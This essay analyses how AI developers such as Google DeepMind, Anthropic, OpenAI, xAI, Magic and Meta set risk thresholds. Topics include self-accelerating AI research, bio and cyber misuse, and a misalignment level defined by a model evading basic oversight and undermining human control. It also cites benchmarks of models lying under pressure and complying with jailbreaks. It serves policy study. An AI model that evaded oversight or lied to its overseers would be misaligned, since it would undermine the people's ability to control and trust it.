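Google DeepMind also has a level for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) still described the company's approach to this risk as exploratory. In version 3.1 of the framework, the company applies that label to the harmful manipulation CCL instead, and it now lists conditions for accepting misalignment risk.

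A model reaches the new Tracked Capability Level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without extra safeguards, Google DeepMind can't rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". The company may accept the risk from such a model if safeguards reduce it to an acceptable level, or if the model is "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. It must also judge the model's security adequate.

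These conditions give reviewers something to check, but they contain no numbers, even for "very unlikely". The omission already matters, because Mowshowitz reports that Google DeepMind couldn't rule out that Argon was approaching this level too.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, considers the new version an improvement overall, particularly for its tracked levels and stronger security standard, but criticises its continued reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. Its framework assigns the final decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming the body or its members.

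### What the framework makes public

| Step | What Google DeepMind's framework contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Severity definition | Separate categories of "significant" and "severe" harm | A number of deaths or an amount of damage in the wording of either CCL |
| 2. Tolerated probability or frequency | Conditions for judging a risk "acceptable" | A probability or frequency in those conditions |
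| 3. Threat scenario and baseline | Attackers with low to medium resources for weapons, "high impact" attacks for cyber, and a baseline without generative AI | The reference scenarios themselves; the Argon report has sections on threat models |
| 4. Effect of the capability on risk | Additional expected harm as the quantity that matters | An estimate of that harm |
| 5. Capability level and safety margin | CCLs in words, with a buffer below them | Why the paths to harm lead to these levels, and the size of the buffer |
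| 6. Test score | Alert thresholds that may draw on test results and expert assessments | The scores that correspond to an alert or a CCL |

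## Two numbers for dangerous acceleration of AI research

AI models now do part of the work of building their successors. If they do enough of it, each new model could arrive sooner than the last, and developers might not have time to test one before the next appears. Anthropic and OpenAI have both set numerical capability thresholds for this danger. Anthropic's is a doubling of the pace of progress, and OpenAI's is a fivefold speed-up. Explaining why they chose these numbers wouldn't help anyone make a weapon, so the main reason for secrecy about biological thresholds doesn't apply here.

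### The wording and a common unit

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives two ways to reach its threshold. The first is for its models to become good enough to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons that likely relate to automated research, which Anthropic judges by looking for a "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of our AI progress".

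OpenAI also gives two ways a model can reach its Critical level for self-improvement. One is to be "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The other is to produce a generational improvement, such as from OpenAI's o1 to o3, "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024". This pace must continue "sustainably for several months".

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (Critical) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up | 2 times | 5 times |
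| Time needed for 12 months of progress at the baseline pace | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| Progress in one year, at the baseline pace | 2 years' worth | 5 years' worth |
| Baseline | No years given in the July description | 2024 |

The gap between the two companies' numbers may be smaller than it looks, because they are multiples of different baselines. If progress had already doubled in speed between 2024 and Anthropic's baseline period, another doubling would make it four times as fast as in 2024, which is close to OpenAI's figure.

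### Where the doubling comes from

The doubling dates back to Anthropic's policy of October 2024, which measured progress in "effective compute". This unit combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in training methods. Anthropic set the line at two years of progress within one year, based on the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35 times a year in that period, so two years of growth would be

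35 × 35 = 1,225,

or roughly 1,000 times.

Anyone who thinks the average was only 10 times a year can redo this calculation and get a limit of 100 times. But the calculation only converts "two years in one" into another unit. It works equally well for one and a half years in one, which gives about 200 times, or three years in one, which gives about 43,000 times.

By July 2026, Anthropic had kept the factor of two but applied it to its own progress, measured with benchmark scores and internal indicators. The 2024 test had concerned the world's most capable model. The new test also counts only acceleration caused by AI, so acceleration from a burst of spending on chips wouldn't count.

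In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and objected that its argument did not account for large accelerations of AI research short of full automation. METR agreed that the risk from the models at the time was very low, but thought the report did not give enough evidence to show this. Anthropic's August risk report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since February.

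According to the July card, fast progress in fields such as weapons development, energy and AI itself could threaten international security or rapidly disrupt the global balance of power. This is a reason to worry about acceleration, but it applies to a speed-up of 1.5 times or 10 times as well as to a doubling.

### Where the fifth comes from

OpenAI is more specific about what would go wrong. It says new capabilities and risks could emerge too quickly for it to identify and deal with them using its current oversight practices, and that people might lose control of the AI system. But it doesn't explain why those practices would be adequate for a fourfold speed-up but not a fivefold one.

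OpenAI also doesn't explain why it chose 2024 as the baseline for the threshold. It published the framework in April 2025, so it may have picked 2024 because it was the last full year.

The framework's example of a generation "sped up to just 4 weeks" implies that one took about 20 weeks in 2024. But OpenAI announced o3 about 14 weeks after releasing a preview of o1 in September 2024, and a fifth of 14 weeks is less than three weeks. The company may have counted from internal dates or rounded the result. Outsiders can't tell, partly because the framework doesn't define a generational improvement. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online commentary, criticizes this omission and notes that "several months" is undefined too.

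The commentary also calls the threshold too permissive. OpenAI describes the fivefold speed-up as a lagging indicator. In the example, where each generation takes four weeks, the company could build three new generations during the 12 weeks it waits to see whether the pace is sustained. This indicator would trigger OpenAI's rule about halting development at Critical only after that wait.

The commentary proposes halting when models succeed half the time at tasks that take people two months, with an independent body judging whether they have reached that point. This would probably give an earlier warning, but someone would still have to justify the two-month figure.

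OpenAI also has an earlier warning, its High tier, which a model reaches if its impact equals giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024. This tier requires stronger security. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's estimate that, by mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The estimate measures how much work the agents do, and an agent's workday may be worth far less than a good engineer's, so it doesn't show that each researcher has the equivalent of three such assistants.

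### How much time safeguards need

A speed limit could be derived from the time that safeguards take. Faster progress becomes dangerous when a model with new abilities arrives before its developer has tested it properly and built the protections it needs. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez describes how this could get worse with each round, as every new model leaves less time to check its successor. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) If work on the safeguards starts at the same time as work on the next capability step, then

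highest safe speed-up = normal length of the step ÷ time needed for the safeguards.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that both normally take 12 months.

| Pace of progress | Length of the capability step | Time without adequate safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12 months | None |
| 2 times | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5 times | 2.4 months | 9.6 months |

Here even Anthropic's lower threshold is too high, because any acceleration leaves a gap. If the safeguards took only four months, the limit would be a threefold speed-up, so a doubling would be safe but a fivefold speed-up wouldn't. If they took two months, both would be safe. No one can check either company's number without estimating how long the safeguards would take.

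A developer with a risk tolerance could also accept a short gap. Suppose each month without adequate safeguards carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, and the developer accepts a 1 in 200 chance per capability step. The gap could then last up to five months. If safeguards take 12 months, the step would have to take at least seven, and the highest acceptable speed-up would be 12 ÷ 7, or about 1.7 times.

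One objection is that AI can also speed up safety work. If it cut the time needed for safeguards in the example from 12 months to six, a doubling of the pace of progress would leave no gap. A developer should therefore compare the speed of AI progress with the speed of safety work.

But some protections are hard to speed up, especially those that involve buildings, laws or trials with human participants. Anthropic doubts that isolated computer networks, a security measure it has explored, are feasible within one to two years, and says powerful AI may be developed in that time. If a safeguard takes two years to put in place and the step that requires it takes one, the developer has to start on the safeguard a year before the step begins, even at the normal pace of research.

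Developers can also slow down, as OpenAI did in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks for similar reasons. In the example, a six-week delay would close about a quarter of the six-month gap that a doubling creates.

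### When acceleration sustains itself

A doubling that stays at a doubling is much less dangerous than one that soon becomes a quadrupling. Which of these happens depends on two things: how much each new model speeds up research, and how much harder the next improvement is to find. In a simple model,

time to next generation = time to last generation × increase in difficulty ÷ gain in research speed.

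Suppose a generation takes 12 months, each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and each improvement takes 1.2 times as much work as the one before. The following generations take 9.6 months, 7.7 months and 6.1 months, and progress keeps accelerating. If each improvement took 1.6 times as much work instead, the next generation would take 12.8 months and the one after that 13.7. AI would still speed up research compared with people working alone, but progress would slow down.

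A developer could set a threshold at the point where research speeds up by more than it gets harder. Neither company's number marks this point. A company might pass it when progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, or might double its rate of progress without passing it, through a few large improvements that can't be repeated.

The available evidence suggests that acceleration may continue. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent it. He adds that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so the public can't check the finding that matters most for whether acceleration will continue.

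### How Anthropic measured the doubling

Anthropic used to rely partly on automated research tasks to show that its models were far from the threshold. By July 2026, these tasks had become too easy. Opus 5 exceeded the top human performance thresholds on all but two of them. On one task, it made a program run 449 times as fast; a 300-fold speedup was meant to represent about 40 hours of human work.

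Anthropic therefore looked at its overall pace of progress. It combined many benchmark scores into one index and compared new models with the earlier trend. Opus 5 scored 162.1 and the slightly older Claude Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. Both were above the old trend line, but Anthropic saw no sign of further acceleration. Internal estimates of productivity and of how much research used AI indicated a meaningful speed-up, but less than a sustained doubling. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 didn't cross the threshold. It kept most of these internal measures private for competitive reasons.

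METR later cast doubt on this conclusion after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on the company's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Its broader estimate was a twofold speed-up, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

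The estimate depends partly on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier system card gave a figure of about 1.7, which rose to 1.9 when METR included recent internal models.

Even an exact figure for the pace of progress would not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast. At the same 80% share, the total speed-up would have to reach 2.25 times before AI alone accounted for a doubling. But under the policy's looser wording, a dramatic acceleration that likely relates to automation is enough, and an overall doubling could qualify.

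In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read its findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" line.

In the investigation, employees using Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet overall progress had only doubled. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, and research also has to wait for experiments to finish. A threshold based on employees' estimates would have produced a very different result from one based on overall progress.

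METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That is a reasonable argument for withholding how AI speeds up the work, but not for leaving out why a doubling is the limit, since a competitor would learn nothing useful from that.

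On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it didn't think that model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the statements can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. The threshold is awkward to apply to a single model because it concerns a company's pace of progress, which can't easily be tested in one model.

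### Waiting periods and capability limits

Amodei has since proposed a rule that doesn't require anyone to measure acceleration. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it to work on future models, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. If a generation took four weeks, as in OpenAI's example, a 60-day wait would roughly triple the time between a model and a successor it helped to build. Older models could continue the research during the wait, so overall progress might slow by much less.

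OpenAI has proposed limits on capability itself in *People must remain in control of the future*. However fast research became, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would still need to explain why each perplexity threshold, or a wait of 60 days rather than 30, keeps the risk acceptable.

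## Benchmark cutoffs at xAI and Magic, and Meta's outcome-based tiers

In 2025, xAI, which makes the Grok models, published exact limits but explained almost nothing about where they came from. Meta described how it set its limits that year but gave almost no numbers. Both companies have since replaced their frameworks, and xAI has dropped its numbers while Meta has added some. Magic, which develops coding models, used a benchmark score only to decide when to start testing for dangerous capabilities.

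### xAI's two limits

In a framework dated 20 August, xAI (2025) set two "risk acceptance criteria" for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set that xAI wrote with SecureBio. Its dishonesty rate also had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

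The framework also defined severity, focusing on requests that posed a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Its threat scenario for biological and chemical weapons had five critical steps at which xAI would restrict a model's help: broadly, planning, getting around supply controls, obtaining materials, understanding the theory and doing the laboratory work. xAI identified the steps with outside experts, including SecureBio and RAND.

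The severity definition describes the requests that worried xAI most, and the five steps determine which topics its filters look for, but the text doesn't connect either to the figure of 1 in 20. xAI doesn't estimate how much more likely a deadly attack becomes if a model answers 1 restricted question in 20, or explain why 1 in 10 would be too many.

In December, xAI (2025) replaced its severity definition with the one in a California law, which covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. It didn't change either limit, which suggests that it hadn't calculated the limits from the severity definition. OpenAI's thresholds barely changed when its severity figures fell, which suggests the same about them.

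xAI's answer rate measures how well safeguards work, and MASK measures a tendency to lie, so neither limit is a capability threshold. An expert-level model might do serious damage by answering 1 restricted question in 20, even though a model that knows little virology could answer all of them without helping anyone. xAI listed several tests of dangerous knowledge and skill but set no cutoff for any of them. It also set no numeric limit for cyberattacks, because outside assessments had found its models less capable than a human professional.

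The limit on dishonesty is even harder to connect to a catastrophe. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an online commentary, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. xAI could justify measuring honesty on the grounds that people will struggle to control a model that lies to them, but that wouldn't explain why it set the limit at lying 50% of the time under pressure.

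### What 1 in 20 means for someone who keeps asking

Suppose a model is exactly at the limit, and a user who wants the answer to one restricted question asks it 100 times. If each attempt is independent, the chance of getting at least one answer is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%.

But the model might always refuse the same 95% of restricted questions and always answer the other 5%. Asking again would then leave the chance of getting an answer to a randomly chosen question at 5%. The difference is much larger for an attacker who needs an answer at each of five steps and can ask 100 times at each.

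| How the model refuses | Chance of getting one particular answer | Chance of getting all five answers |
|---|---|---|
| Each attempt is independent | 99.4% | 97% |
| The same questions always get the same treatment | 5% | About 1 in 3.2 million |

The second row assumes that the questions the model answers are scattered at random across the steps. Real models probably fall between the two rows. Rewording a refused question sometimes gets an answer, but a company may block an account long before its hundredth attempt.

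xAI could have used its five steps to derive a limit. As in the earlier invented example, suppose that somebody attempts an attack once every two years and that the tolerance is 1 in 2,000 per year. Suppose also that an attacker who gets all the necessary answers succeeds one time in ten, and that one who doesn't get them always fails. The highest acceptable chance of getting the answers is then

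(1 ÷ 2,000) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1) = 1%.

If refusals are consistent and the attacker needs only one answer, the model can answer at most 1 restricted question in 100. If the attacker needs all five answers, it can answer about 2 in 5, because 0.4⁵ is roughly 1%. If attempts are independent and the attacker needs one answer but can try 100 times, the limit falls to about 1 in 10,000. xAI's figure of 1 in 20 is within this range, so it could be far too strict or far too lax.

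The choice of test also matters. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model complied with at most 2% of harmful chat requests, even when users tried to jailbreak it. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks as an agent, the violation rate was 30%. The limit of 1 in 20 applied only to restricted questions about biology and chemistry, so the AgentHarm result didn't breach it.

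xAI's first model cards also left doubts about how it applied the limits. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company didn't say whether it had met the limit of 1 in 20. It also played down the MASK results of a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant. The framework made no such exception for coding models.

### How the numbers disappeared

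The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June omits both limits, the figures for deaths and damage, and the list of steps towards a biological weapon. In 2025, xAI said it planned to add thresholds for other benchmarks, but the new framework doesn't name any benchmark as a basis for decisions.

xAI now describes a process that is closer to a full derivation. The company says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for each risk, applies acceptance criteria with a safety margin, and reviews risk tiers. It doesn't publish the estimates, criteria, margin or tiers. xAI may still use the old limits internally, and it may have better reasons for its current ones. But outsiders can check less than they could in 2025, when they could at least compare a reported answer rate with the old limit of 1 in 20.

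### Magic's trigger for further tests

Magic's 2024 policy described four threats: cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy themselves and survive on their own, and help with biological weapons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes Magic's commitment to develop detailed tests for these threats before deploying frontier coding models. A score on a coding benchmark would trigger further evaluation.

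This kind of number needs less justification than a limit on acceptable risk. Like Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, it only has to be low enough that testing starts before a model becomes dangerous. If Magic set it too low, the company would run some unnecessary tests.

A coding score is a better warning for some of the four threats than for others. Programming skill is directly useful for cyberattacks and AI research, but a model could learn a lot of virology without improving at programming. The trigger would also fail if Magic stopped running the benchmark, or if the problems leaked into training data and made the scores meaningless.

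METR still listed the policy among twelve published ones in December 2025. It found that the policy included conditions for halting development but not deployment. Searches did not confirm the triggering score or the later status of the benchmark and the policy.

### One of Meta's chains, from outcome to capability

Most developers start with a dangerous capability, but Meta (2025) started with catastrophic outcomes and worked backwards. The Frontier Model Forum calls this an outcome-based approach and says it tries to allow for the fact that the same ability can be useful or harmful. One of Meta's chains for cyberattacks has three links:

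1. **Outcome:** an automated attack compromises a large company's network from start to finish, even though the company follows best security practice.
2. **Threat scenario:** the attacker uses a model to automate the whole operation, for example to demand a ransom or steal critical intellectual property. This costs much less than hiring criminals on the black market, takes little time, or both.
3. **Enabling capability:** the model can reliably solve complex hacking exercises at the level of a professional.

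Readers can dispute each link. A model might do well in hacking exercises but fail against defenders who notice an intrusion and respond. The outcome may also not be catastrophic, since a ransom attack on one company might cost it only a few million dollars. Meta defines catastrophic outcomes as large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible, but gives no number of deaths or amount of damage.

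### The "uniquely enable" test

Meta first tested whether a model had the enabling capabilities for a scenario. If it did, Meta asked whether the model would "uniquely enable" the scenario, meaning that the scenario wouldn't occur without that particular model. If so, the model was in the Critical tier, and Meta would stop developing it if it couldn't reduce the risk. A model that provided only "significant uplift" was in the High tier, and Meta wouldn't release it until it had reduced the risk to Moderate.

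Read literally, the test for Critical is very hard to meet, because the model must uniquely enable the attack. If an attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts without the model and 500 times with it, the model makes success far more likely but doesn't uniquely enable the attack, which could succeed without it. This model would presumably fall in the High tier. Similarly, if two companies have equally capable models, neither model uniquely enables the attack, because an attacker could use either one.

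This undermines one of Meta's arguments. Each scenario covers an essential part of the path to a catastrophe, so Meta reasoned that a model that doesn't uniquely enable the scenario can't be used to cause the outcome. But a model may not uniquely enable a scenario because the attacker has an alternative, and it could still help the attacker. The conclusion would follow only if Meta tested whether the model enables the scenario at all.

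Meta's process ends in expert judgement rather than a probability or a score. Meta wrote in its footnotes that the science of evaluation wasn't robust enough to provide definitive metrics for uplift. It also thought it was impossible to define a fixed set of scores that would show sufficient performance across the enabling capabilities. Experts therefore discussed the evidence, and senior staff approved the final assessment of uplift.

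This is a fair reason not to claim certainty, but Meta could still have published provisional scores with the reasoning behind them. Without such scores, two readers who accept the whole chain could disagree about whether a model is High or Moderate, and neither could point to a result that would settle it.

A model's tier could also fall without any change to the model. When a model appeared to reach Critical, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found some, it would add new scenarios to the framework and reassess the model, which might then count as High. This makes sense if the original scenario covered too little of the path to the catastrophe, but the procedure is open to the same abuse as Google DeepMind's freedom to change an alert threshold after a model has crossed it.

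### Meta's numbers from 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the earlier document in April 2026. Its main test is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, meaning it would be "a material factor" in the outcome. A model can now meet this test even if a rival's model would help just as much. Meta kept "uniquely enable" as one of two ways for a model to reach the Critical tier.

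The tiers' instructions sound less strict than before. Critical changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and High from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta nevertheless calls the new framework "more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The practical change may be small, since the 2025 version also let Meta proceed once it had reduced the risk enough.

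Meta also introduced scores, although it described the ones for refusals and behaviour as illustrative.

| What Meta tests | Score | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Simple hacking exercises | Below 75% success within ten attempts, in every category | Rules out a High rating for the main hacking scenarios |
| Refusals on BioTIER, a set of questions about biological weapons | At least 80% safe responses, and at least 40% under attack | Part of the standard for releasing a model above the Moderate tier |
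| MASK | At least 40% | Acceptable behaviour in a model with certain advanced skills |
| Agent Misalignment | At most 50% | The same |

Unlike xAI's answer rate, the hacking cutoff takes repeated attempts into account. If attempts are independent and the exercises are equally hard, a model with a 13% chance of success on each attempt reaches 75% within ten attempts. Meta uses the cutoff as an early warning. A model that reaches it gets a provisional High rating until Meta has tested it on realistic networks and software.

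Meta gives no reason for choosing 75% rather than 50%, and its other scores are no easier to trace. Its standard for BioTIER allows unsafe responses to 1 question in 5, four times the rate xAI used to allow, though the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty and danger. On MASK, if Meta's 40% is the share of responses without a lie, a model could lie in up to 60% of cases and pass. xAI's limit was just under 50%, and neither company explains its choice.

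### Precision without traceability

A threshold's precision is a poor guide to whether anyone can trace it. xAI's 2025 limits were precise, but readers couldn't trace them back to a level of harm. Meta's chains from the same year gave readers more reasoning to follow but no score to check. Meta made its thresholds more precise by adding scores in 2026, but it still didn't give reasons for those scores.

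| Step | xAI | Magic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Severity definition | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in August 2025; California's definition in December; no figures in June 2026 | Examples of severe threats, such as a viable pandemic agent | "Large scale, devastating" harm, without a number |
| 2. Tolerated probability or frequency | None; the "risk acceptance criteria" of 2025 were limits on test results | None found | None |
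| 3. Threat scenario and baseline | Five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon in 2025; only broad descriptions of risks in 2026 | Four threats | Scenarios for each outcome; since 2026, a baseline without general-purpose AI |
| 4. Effect of the capability on risk | No estimate, though xAI now says that it makes them | None found | "Substantially contribute"; no estimate |
| 5. Capability level and safety margin | No capability level; an unspecified margin in 2026 | Illustrative levels in words | Tiers and enabling capabilities, mostly in words |
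| 6. Test score | 1 in 20 and 1 in 2 in 2025, neither a measure of capability; none in 2026 | A coding score that triggered further tests | None in 2025; several in 2026, without a link to a level of risk |

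## Outside attempts to derive thresholds from risk

No major developer publishes an estimate of the annual probability of a catastrophe alongside its thresholds. Outside researchers have published such estimates. Some have also worked out how the probability would change if a model reached a particular test result, which is the step of the derivation that developers most often omit.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

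Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the results. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% assuming AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic set its cutoff for that test at the average expert score.

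This survey combines a definition of severity, a baseline probability and an estimate of how much a capability adds to that probability. The capability is a score on an existing test, so a company willing to accept a 1.5% risk could have used that score as a threshold straight away.

The survey also covered safeguards, in a different scenario. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the median expert expected a yearly risk of 1.25%. This estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA synthesis firms to screen their customers and orders. Part of the reduction depends on a law about another industry, so a developer can't credit all of it to its own safeguards.

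Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, according to tests that the institute ran with SecureBio. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a later survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Its median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though o3's result was by then months old, so that result shouldn't be taken to mean that the risk had jumped to 1.5%. The two panels differed, and the second may have been counting on safeguards. People may also attach more significance to a test score when no model has reached it yet.

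### From a trial result to deaths per year

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a GovAI report, gives the fullest outside derivation. It covers one threat scenario, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Righetti describes two capability thresholds in terms of possible experiments. A model reaches the first if a randomised trial finds that it enables an additional 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. It reaches the second if an expert panel judges that it helps people write satisfactory attack plans.

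Righetti then estimates what would happen if a model reached both thresholds and nobody added safeguards. These are some of the inputs.

| Input | Without AI help | With AI past both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory training who could make such a virus | 20% | 40% |
| Science and engineering graduates who could | 1% | 11% |
| Other people who could | 0.1% | 1% |
| Yearly attempts per million capable graduates | 0.03 | 0.06 |
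| Chance that an attack starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The estimated chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000. The number of people able to carry out an attack grows elevenfold, but the risk grows only about sevenfold, largely because Righetti assumes that the newly capable people are less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. Readers can change that assumption in an online version of the calculation.

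Righetti's 90% interval for the risk with AI is wide, running from 0.15% to 13%, and its lower end equals the central estimate without AI. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower medians of 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it.

Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year, or roughly $8 million per death, and concludes that such a model would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI's figure describes the size of a harm, however unlikely, but Righetti compares it with the average harm per year, which in effect turns a severity definition into a risk tolerance. OpenAI's framework has no such tolerance, though this would be a reasonable one to propose.

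### Cyberattacks, one step at a time

Cyberattacks are common enough to provide some data. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated the damage from nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The lead author works at SaferAI, as do Campos and Papadatos, who also took part. For each kind of attack, they calculated

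expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

They divided each attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, so small improvements compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has four steps and each succeeds half the time, so the whole attack succeeds 6% of the time. If AI raises each step to 60%, the attack succeeds 13% of the time. If AI also attracts 50% more attackers, expected damage about triples.

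To connect this calculation to test scores, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, one of hacking exercises and one of real software flaws. They picked tasks of increasing difficulty and, for each one, asked cybersecurity experts to estimate every input to the calculation, assuming AI could solve tasks up to that difficulty. The experts gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed their differences in a workshop, and revised their answers. This method is close to the expert survey that Campos and colleagues had recommended. A developer that had set a dollar limit on expected damage could use the answers to find the hardest task a model could solve without exceeding that limit.

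The work is slow, though. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, and only 9 of the 43 experts the team approached took part. For the other scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts instead, and a human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

The estimated damage with the best AI systems of October 2025 was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios and lower in the other two. Murray and colleagues attribute the two decreases partly to the simulated experts, which predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers and gave ranges too narrow to include the rare, very costly attacks that raise an average. In the ransomware scenario, where the team could compare human and simulated experts, some of the human estimates of the increase were more than ten times as high as the simulated ones. The human experts made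 some odd estimates too, including one that was three times lower than the baseline, apparently because the expert hadn't taken the baseline into account. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed companies' cyber thresholds in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a paper for Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. They found that the thresholds typically are not grounded in specific threat models. They recommend Bayesian networks, which Murray and colleagues also used. In these networks, the probabilities for each uncertain quantity depend on the quantities that influence it, so new evidence about one changes the estimates for others.

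Jackson and colleagues apply the idea to phishing. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 5% of people fall for a generic email and 15% for a personalised one. If AI raises the share of personalised emails from 10% to 80%, the success rate rises from 6% to 13%. If AI also improves email filters so that they stop half of both kinds of email, the rate falls to 6.5%. A test of how well a model writes emails would miss the effect of the filters. Jackson and colleagues don't propose a specific threshold because they wanted to provide a method for developing one.

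*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calls for a common minimum that outsiders could audit at every company. It converts cyber thresholds into expected yearly damage, with a multiplier for how the developer releases the model. The multiplier is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public interface, less than 1 for restricted access, and potentially more than 1 if the developer publishes the weights. The same model could therefore be acceptable under one form of release but not another.

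Anterola and colleagues' choice of baseline shows how much can depend on one input. They use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. People reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. If a regulator decided that AI may add $1 billion of damage a year, the permitted increase would be 0.2% over the first figure or 6% over the second. Anterola and colleagues describe their other inputs, including attack volumes and success rates, as their own illustrative values.

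They consider the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a numerical minimum, which would have to be one number that every company must meet. Righetti published numbers from similarly thin evidence, but to help people decide whether to worry, and a wide range can help with that.

### Who should choose, and on what evidence

None of this research settles how much risk is acceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Berkeley report, describes how to approach that decision but deliberately draws no red lines itself. It recommends estimating the likelihood and severity of each harm, comparing the risk with a suitable baseline to tell a minimal increase from a substantial one, and leaving a margin of safety. It also recommends that developers, governments and others deliberate together, and it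 favours "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety.

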